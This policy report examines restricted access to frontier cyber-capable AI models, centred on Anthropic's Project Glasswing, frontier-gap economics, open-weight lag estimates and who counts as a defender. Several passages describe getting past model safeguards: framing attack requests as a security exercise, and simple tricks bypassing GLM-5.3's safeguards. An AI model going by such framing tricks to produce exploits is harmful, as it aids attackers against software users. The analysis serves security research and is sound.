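# Who counts as a defender? Security, restricted AI and the entrenchment of power

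## What a standing defender advantage is and how it could protect people

Large AI models can now find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and write the repairs. A hospital's security staff can use these abilities, but so can criminals who want to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. Developers and governments therefore have to decide who gets the strongest models, and when. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software without human help. Instead of selling it to the public, Anthropic gave it to roughly 50 organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Other developers and some governments have made or proposed similar arrangements, reasoning that people who protect others should have better tools than people who attack them.

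A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, and nobody can recall those parameters once they are released. The *frontier gap* is the difference in capability, or the delay in months, between the best models and those anyone can obtain. Developers keep the gap open through *restricted access*, offering a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to approved users. Some run a *vetted access programme*, a standing scheme in which users prove their identity and purpose. A *defender* is anyone who receives better AI on the grounds that they protect others, though people disagree about who should qualify.

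Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model can break into most web browsers. It gives the browser makers access for six months so they can fix the flaws they find, then releases the model to everyone. This one-time head start uses what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an *adaptation buffer*, the limited time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, which society can use to prepare. Now suppose the browser makers also get every later model early, and the public never receives a model until the defenders have a stronger one. A *standing defender advantage* is a frontier gap kept open indefinitely in this way, so that chosen defenders always have better AI than attackers. Most of the superiority that a one-time head start gives the favoured organisations ends when the head start does, but a standing advantage has no end date, and somebody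 has to keep deciding which organisations receive it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement in which the company added about 150 organisations to the scheme on 2 June, ends with the hope "to enable a permanent advantage for defenders." This could mean at least two things. The advantage could come from safer software, if defenders repair old code and check new code before release so that attackers find less to exploit, whichever models they own. Or it could come from the models, if defenders always have ones a generation ahead of the attackers' models. Anthropic does not say which it means, but in the same announcement it says that it wants to release Mythos-level capabilities generally once it has strong enough safeguards, which fits the first reading better.

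### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

A permanent lead in models may sound impossible, given how quickly AI gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy; by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use that example and then show why falling costs need not close the gap. Their model starts from the money a developer spends on *compute*, the computing used to train a model:

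$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

Here *i* is the investment and *p* is the performance of the finished model. *f_h* converts money into computer operations, and *f_a* converts operations into performance. Together they make *f_c*, which Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. *f_c* rises every year because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

That rise has two effects. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls each year, so more people can afford it. This is the *access effect*. A given budget also buys a better model each year, for the richest developer as much as for anyone else. This is the *performance effect*. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with three developers: a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. At first none of them can build a model with some Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to build one, then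 the medium-sized company, and later the individual. By then the large investor can build models with capabilities that neither of the others can reach.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many models and tests on a single scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. "Effective compute" means computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and a leader spends $100 million every year.

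| Time | Cost of today's capability | Effective compute the leader's $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 million | 1 |
| After 1 year | about $17 million | 6 times as much |
| After 2 years | about $2.8 million | 36 times as much |
| After 3 years | about $0.5 million | 216 times as much |

The table also implies that a follower with the same algorithms and 1/*R* of the leader's budget reaches each capability log *R* / log 6 years after the leader. That is about 15 months for a follower with a tenth of the budget and about 31 months for one with a hundredth. The delay does not shrink over time, even though every capability eventually becomes common. So a frontier gap can persist without any policy to maintain it, and a standing defender advantage is partly a decision about who gets to use that gap.

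The example is simplified. Thirty-six times the effective compute does not make a model 36 times as capable, because returns diminish. The example also ignores improvements in chips, whose value for money doubles about every two years by the estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite. That would bring the two-year cost down to roughly $1.4 million. Leaders also increase their spending. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide is growing about 2.5 times a year. A leader whose training budget grew at that pace would increase its effective compute 15-fold a year instead of sixfold. Leading developers also keep their best methods secret, which denies followers part of the efficiency gain.

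The gap also narrows in other ways. A developer can publish its model's parameters, a spy can steal them, and an employee can take methods to a new job. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. Pilz and colleagues add that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs were reading handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a leader gains nothing from doing it slightly better while everyone else catches up. If breaking into a given kind of system has a similar ceiling, having better models will eventually stop protecting that system. Even then, the leaders could run many more copies of their models than a poorer attacker could.

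### What a newer model can and cannot defend against

The two effects correspond to two kinds of policy target that Toner distinguishes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A *frontier target* concerns whichever models are best at the moment. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can keep watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters, year after year. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. That ability stays just as dangerous while the cost of building it falls rapidly. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to suspect anybody who owns a large plot of land. She concludes that society should use the delay to prepare. The report covers objections to this view later.

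Preparation covers much more than AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It groups measures by where they interrupt the harm. For an attack on the electricity supply, *avoidance* means making the attempt harder or riskier, for instance through international agreements to prosecute attackers. *Defence* means finding and patching the flaw beforehand so that the attempt fails. *Remedy* means limiting the harm when the attack succeeds, for instance with backup power at the hospital. A better model helps most with defence, whereas the backup generator works no matter who owns the best AI. Toner would also count the buffer as starting before a capability arrives, once testers can see clearly that it is coming.

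In a footnote, Toner reports an argument she has heard from others for a standing advantage. It holds that even if a dangerous capability is a fixed target, the frontier still matters, because defenders can use the newest model to protect against anything older. A GPT-6-level defence would stop GPT-5-level hacking, and the biological knowledge of one generation of models would yield vaccines against viruses engineered with the previous one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one of several uses of the buffer. Bernardi and colleagues support the idea more strongly, and recommend that governments give companies incentives to provide defensive AI, since widely available systems may lag behind the frontier.

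For software, the argument depends on three things. The newer model has to find nearly every flaw that the older one will find, the software's owner has to write a repair, and the repair has to reach people's machines before attackers get the older model. A lead helps a great deal when finding flaws and writing fixes are the slow steps. Glasswing's first partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it, however many copies of a weaker model they run. But Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

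*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how an attacker can use the delay before a security fix reaches users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a fix some time before users receive the fixed version. The researchers gave that code to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and allowed it up to 48 hours per attempt. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws, then built a web page that copied a file from any visitor's computer. This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. On the latest versions, the model also needed a flaw that nobody had published, in effect a *zero-day*, which is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix.

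This result is limited evidence. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, mostly before the cheap attacks became possible, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the footnote's argument. The attacking model did not need to match the defenders' model, because the defenders' own fixes revealed where the flaws were. If better models lead to more published fixes, they also give attackers more clues. Ament and colleagues recommend a mostly organisational remedy, which is to keep fixes private until they are ready and release them faster.

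A lead helps least where attack is inherently easier than defence. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone designs a toxic agent with a fairly good protein model, and even a much better model may not find a cure. They say governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself in such cases. Toner's sketch for biology relies heavily on measures other than better models, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

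### How far open-weight models trail

All of this depends on how long the buffer lasts, and testers have published several estimates since the summer of 2026. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, because attackers can use open-weight models with no company watching. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first public figure in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it matched a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result, finding that the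 June model had the hacking skills of a February one.

Models improve a lot during a lag of four to seven months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. At that rate, the leading models could complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model could. The true difference was probably larger, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. The two governments also jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside Chrome, the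 American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it had strong skills of the kind that set Mythos Preview apart, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's independent scores support their judgment of the model's skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give October scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index of 160 for GLM-5.3, 165 for Mythos Preview, and 171 for the newest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.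 They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). The first open-weight model to come close came out less than three months after that prediction, and less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. The forecast was therefore too slow by Fasano and colleagues' standard. But GLM-5.3 was still a little below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in October, and one such model is not "many other companies", so a strict reader could call the forecast roughly right. The earlier date is the better one for planning repairs.

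AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger defences than the July one and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, broke into it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Within months of an open-weight model approaching Mythos Preview, closed models were doing something harder, which is an example of the performance effect.

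The delay is shorter for general ability than for hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares release dates on a common scale and finds that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the public frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its parameters came out a month earlier, and such a lag grows daily until the next release. Raschka counts only publicly available models and says that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. These figures therefore understate how far ahead of the public defenders are when they have early access to a restricted model.

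The measured delays are also shorter than the difference in spending alone would suggest. In the worked example, a delay of six to seven months corresponds to a leader who spends only about two and a half to three times as much as the follower. Yet by Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That sevenfold difference would give a delay of around 13 months. National totals are a crude stand-in for the budget of a single model, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that followers get a good part of their progress from the leaders. If so, anyone who wanted to maintain the gap would have to restrict what followers get from leaders, as well as access to the models.

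Nobody has yet measured how much harm the delay prevented. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible damage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a run of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack, so the Firefox attacker, for example, still has to bring victims to the page. The quiet weeks after August are consistent with his view that people had exaggerated the danger, but equally consistent with the view that defenders had used their head start to fix the worst flaws first.

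### Who is a defender, and who is subject to the lead

One way to pick defenders is by role, meaning what an organisation is responsible for. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners largely on this basis, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours large, well-known organisations. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteer maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but few of them would pass the test. An organisation can also have more than one role, as an intelligence agency does when it secures its own country's networks and breaks into those of others.

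A developer can instead grant access by identity, requiring users to prove who they are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they use the models most capable of exploiting software. Registration gives the company someone to hold responsible, but it does not reveal what that person will do, and it shuts out people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

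The remaining option is to judge what the model is used for. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to grant Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks, and the safeguards on public models are meant to block harmful requests from anyone. Use is closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to check. Security teams routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses, so the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. When Ament and colleagues built their Firefox attacks, they told the model it was a security exercise. They write that, apart from that framing, nothing they did would have looked different coming from a real attacker, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

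Choosing who counts as a defender also determines who is left with weaker tools. The defenders gain power over those people, even if they don't want it. This matters most under *exclusive access*, when only a few people can use AI capabilities that are important for gaining or keeping power. The danger is *entrenchment*, in which those who hold power become harder to compete with, remove or hold to account.

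Defenders' advantage extends over the citizens they protect, because protection can require surveillance. Pilz and colleagues note that a system to shield people from AI-driven manipulation might have to monitor their private messages, and that automated defences may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. Citizens with weaker tools would struggle to check how such a system uses the data it collects.

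Rivals include competing companies, political opponents and other states. Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to bring outsized rewards where the prize goes to whoever is slightly better, as in share trading or a lawsuit. A company that builds its model into products customers find hard to leave can also keep its market position after others have caught up on quality. A security programme that gives large firms better AI for defence may give them a commercial lead too, unless the terms limit the AI to defensive work.

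Dissidents are in the weakest position because the state they oppose may be the one that certifies defenders. An activist who cannot safely register under a real name will not get the better tools. A police force can use the Firefox attack to read a list of sources from a journalist's computer, just as a thief can. A lead that protects dissidents and journalists from criminals can leave them more exposed to their own government.

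## Project Glasswing: who was chosen and who benefited

In late March 2026, a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company warned in the draft that a wave of such models would exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get the model. Many of them had already been using it for several weeks.

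Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's cloud computing, and Apple makes phones and computers. Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA make chips and network equipment, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The last two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. IBM said in May that it had joined. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, again without publishing a list. These additions brought in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered.

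Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Nearly all of the support was computing that can find flaws and draft repairs, with very little money to pay people to check and ship those repairs.

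### Choosing by reach

Anthropic gave its clearest criterion in June, when it wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This figure was not a minimum for entry, and Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it had calculated it. New partners also had to meet the company's security requirements.

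There is a good case for choosing participants by reach, even though it favours large companies. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries where Anthropic does not operate. A hospital that received the model could protect little beyond its own systems.

Several kinds of defender did not get the model. Anthropic's terms bar firms controlled from China or Russia from all its models, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the most thorough study of Glasswing so far. In September 2025 the company had extended that ban to majority-owned subsidiaries, wherever they operate. The model also did not go to independent security researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws, often for rewards called bug bounties. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate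 programme. Governments also argued over membership. The White House opposed an expansion and an EU agency was left out, as a later section describes.

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members. It consulted its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before the June expansion. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, but in October it moved the members into one tier of its own Cyber Verification Program, so it still decides who qualifies.

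### How far ahead the model was

The value of being chosen depended on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models everyone else could use. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any exercise at that level before April 2025. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company mentioned earlier, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

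A newer version of Mythos did better in May. It completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI says in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Glasswing's partners received this version, so the April figures understated their advantage.

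The American results are more mixed. ExploitBench, the test on Chrome's code engine, measures the share of attack goals a model reaches. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and the best Chinese open-weight model of the time scored 21.4%. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on both models, so ordinary GPT-5.5 customers would have run into blocks that Glasswing's partners did not face.

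Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measure how well a model builds an attack from a known flaw. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and Glasswing paid for much more searching. Mozilla, for example, found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, but some of that difference may come from how hard Mozilla looked.

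If extra searching explains most of the new discoveries, Anthropic could have achieved much of the same protection by paying outsiders to search with public models, without creating a favoured group. According to Epoch AI, though, Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, both of which would save people time.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. By one measure, it took a little over four. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat the newer American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Epoch AI had already judged that test nearly exhausted, so it no longer separates strong models well. GLM-5.3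 also trailed both American models at building attacks.

### What access did to the partners' software

Most flaws that become public receive an entry in a shared international list, with the date, the affected products, a severity score and often the finder's name. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 that appear only in China's national database. He treats the twelve launch partners and IBM as the firms with access.

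A simple count of their flaws before and after April would prove little, since AI was improving for everybody. Mosk therefore compares the change at these 13 firms with the change at 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, which could not get the model at any point. His main equation covers the six months before and the six months after the launch:

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

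*N* is the number of flaws disclosed in firm *i*'s products in month *t*. The term α accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having more code than Tenda, and δ accounts for anything that affects all firms in a given month. β is the extra growth at firms with access, and ε is random variation. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures at firms with access rose by roughly 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of the previous 29. A method suited to so few firms gives a range of about 40% to 240% for the increase. Mosk finds no effect when he repeats the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, which is reassuring.

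Mosk also compares the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and SAP. Relative to these firms, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the result is weakly significant. The smaller rise may reflect the shorter period, since this comparison stops at the end of May because some of the 26 may have joined in June. Against the Chinese firms, the rises in the first two months were about 27% and 68%, and most of the growth came later. The comparison group may also include firms that had the model. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with it, yet Mosk counts Cloudflare among the firms without it. Any such mistake makes the measured effect too small.

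Another of Mosk's checks suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allows for a separate jump from February onwards, the increase he attributes to Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. Some of the February jump may be due to Mythos Preview, since partners were already using it in March, but the model's effect could still be well short of a doubling.

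The extra flaws included serious ones. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level relative to the Chinese firms, and those that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that can be found only by understanding how a program is meant to behave rose about as much as those that a crash reveals. The partners were not just clearing out old reports, since the typical delay between reserving an entry in the list and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

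The gains were very uneven, though, as Mosk's monthly averages show:

| Firm | Before April 2026 | April and May | June to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| IBM | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a named partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Huawei (barred) | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the partners' total rise by the summer. The Linux Foundation's count hardly changed, but it appears to exclude the thousands of entries for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

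It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the partners' own use of the model. Flaws credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, an eightfold increase consistent with access producing new discoveries. But reports from outside the firms rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms. Mosk counts reports from AI companies as outside reports, so some of those outsiders had Mythos Preview. Many others were newcomers, who may have been using public models.

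Mosk found no sign that the partners took longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that records when it reports a flaw and when the vendor fixes it. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users also kept up, typically shipping fixes within a day of publication.

Both measures exclude undisclosed flaws. The extra disclosures at Mosk's 13 firms come to only about 470 a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's first partners had found by late May. A large backlog of undisclosed flaws could therefore have built up without appearing in his data.

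### Fewer attacks, or just more disclosures?

A zero-day leaves users with no fix to install, so a fall in zero-day attacks would be the strongest evidence that Glasswing protected people. Mosk appears to find such a fall. After the launch, the probability that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

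Those figures are shares of disclosed flaws, and a share can fall without anyone being safer. Suppose the partners disclose 400 flaws in a month and attackers are already using four of them, or 1%. If the partners then disclose 800 more flaws that no attacker knew about, the share drops to a third of 1%, but attackers are still using the same four. This is roughly what happened with the partners' products, where the number of zero-days did not change detectably. Mosk calls the falling probability "suggestive rather than established."

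He gives good reasons why a real benefit might not show up yet. Before Glasswing began, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in the summer, and the partners see only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. Going by the standard error he reports, the true change in the number of zero-days by May could be anywhere from a 70% fall to an 80% rise. The comparison with Chinese firms is also weak because researchers usually detect attacks on Chinese products much later, typically 175 days after publication, while half of the known attacks on the partners' products come to light by the day of publication.

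The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that publishing these extra flaws did not lead to a matching rise in attacks within three months. Such a rise was a real risk, because the new flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones by a standard scoring system. The number with published working attack code also rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick only the most rewarding flaws.

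His data end when the vendor ships a fix, so they don't show when users install it. Some users could be worse off for a while. A hospital that takes months to update its computers now runs software with more publicly known flaws, and attackers have more ready-made code for exploiting them. The Firefox experiments described earlier show how cheaply an attacker could use that delay.

### Outside researchers moved to other companies' code

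Large companies have long relied on outsiders to find some of the flaws in their code. When a company's staff can search that code with a much better model, an outsider is less likely to find something first and collect the reward. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were just as likely as before to be active in a given month.

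The 57% drop applies to established specialists. Total outside reports to the partners roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024. The drop is also small in absolute terms. Most of the 981 researchers who did most of their 2024 work on the partners' code report very few flaws, so it amounts to about one fewer per researcher every two years. Their output there was already falling gradually during 2025, so part of the decline may be unrelated to Glasswing. Mosk does not measure their income, but he mentions changes in bounty prices that suggest it fell.

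Mosk thinks this move benefited firms without access, because the researchers took their skills to code that the model had not reached. The effect appears in his data, but it must be tiny. On the averages he reports, those 981 researchers would find fewer than 30 extra flaws a month in other non-Chinese firms' products, compared with the more than 3,000 a month that those firms together disclosed before the launch.

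Firms outside the scheme gained more directly from using the partners' products. A small company that runs Windows, Chrome and Cisco equipment benefits from every fix to them, and so do users in China and Russia. People with a Tenda router or a Huawei phone had less protection, because the makers of those devices could use only models weaker than Mythos Preview.

### What open-source maintainers said

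Open-source software is a harder case because companies everywhere depend on it but volunteers often maintain it. At the launch, Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, argued that the best security tools had always gone to organisations with large budgets. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) said access should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few with the cash and the headcount." He presented free access for maintainers as the way to prevent that. His foundation was a launch partner and most of the donations went through it, so he was not a neutral judge. But he also reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been sceptical, now found some AI-written patches "pretty good."

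For most projects, however, Glasswing meant that Anthropic scanned their code and sent them reports. By 22 May, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. These are good rates for automated reports, and they suggest the scan turned up thousands of serious flaws in code that much of the internet depends on.

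On the same date, Openwall (2026), an open-source security news site, copied figures on fixes from Anthropic's public dashboard. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 that had been fixed, or about 6%. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly so that they could keep up.

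Companies using a weaker model did much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If so, staff time mattered more than access to the best model, and $4 million in donations was small relative to the shortage.

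Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In an account reposted as *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), he says he accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview and signed the contract, then waited for weeks without receiving the model. Eventually someone else with access scanned curl for him and sent a report. It contained one real, low-severity flaw and, according to Epoch AI, four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more or better problems than the AI tools he already used. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this is weak evidence about ordinary software, but it suggests that careful work with public tools can catch most of what the restricted model would find.

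His larger problem was the number of reports. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* recalls that he had complained at the start of the year about worthless AI-written bug reports. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) says that around March such "slop" gave way to "high quality chaos," meaning reports that were real and needed attention. The project then announced that it would accept no security reports during July. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) shows that by the autumn he was preparing fixes for 22 flaws and had brought the release forward because one was significant. Unless most of those flaws entered the code after May, the scan with Mythos Preview had missed many of them.

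### What the partners gained for themselves

Mosk counts flaws, repairs and attacks, which do not measure market power. A test of competitive advantage would need to show whether the partners won customers, raised prices or pulled ahead in new products. There are still reasons to suspect that they gained some advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could tell customers in April that they were working with the strongest hacking model available, while rivals such as Fortinet and Check Point were not on the public list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell participants access to the model through their cloud services. The model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which benefited the bank and its customer but did not make shared software safer.

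Other facts suggest that the commercial advantage was limited. Anthropic gave access for defensive work, and anyone could soon buy models nearly as good at ordinary programming, so rivals without access were not far behind in building products. In CAISI's test of rewriting programs in a different language, Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, which is within the margin of error. The large difference was in attacking software, and the terms did not allow partners to attack their competitors.

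In this first round, the public probably gained more than the partners' rivals lost. Many people got fixes for serious flaws, and by the end of the summer the partners were already losing their exclusive use of the strongest hacking model. That judgement depends on the partners' lead being short. If Anthropic gave the same firms every new model first, their products would keep getting safer relative to those of excluded firms, and customers who care about security would have more and more reason to choose them. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control in which a private company decides which countries' firms get a strategic technology.

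Anthropic itself gained a collection of undisclosed software flaws that no partner had. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out at the launch that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer quoted her in a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. According to its own figures, Anthropic knew on 22 May of 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. It said it was reporting them as fast as it could, and its rules require it to do so. Until it did, the people who ran that software had to trust the company to keep the list safe and use it only for repairs.

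## Vetted access and limits on rival AI developers

Anthropic chose which organisations joined Glasswing. By December 2026, an independent security researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply for access to Anthropic's strongest model and expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run vetted access programmes with published criteria, but each company writes its own criteria and judges every application itself.

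### How the two programmes grew

OpenAI widened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in April 2026 and added a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, the new model refused fewer security requests than the ordinary model and could analyse compiled software without its source code, which is how analysts usually have to study malware. OpenAI reasoned that risk depends on who uses a model and how, as well as on what the model can do. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed, though OpenAI advised most teams to use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access. The company now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

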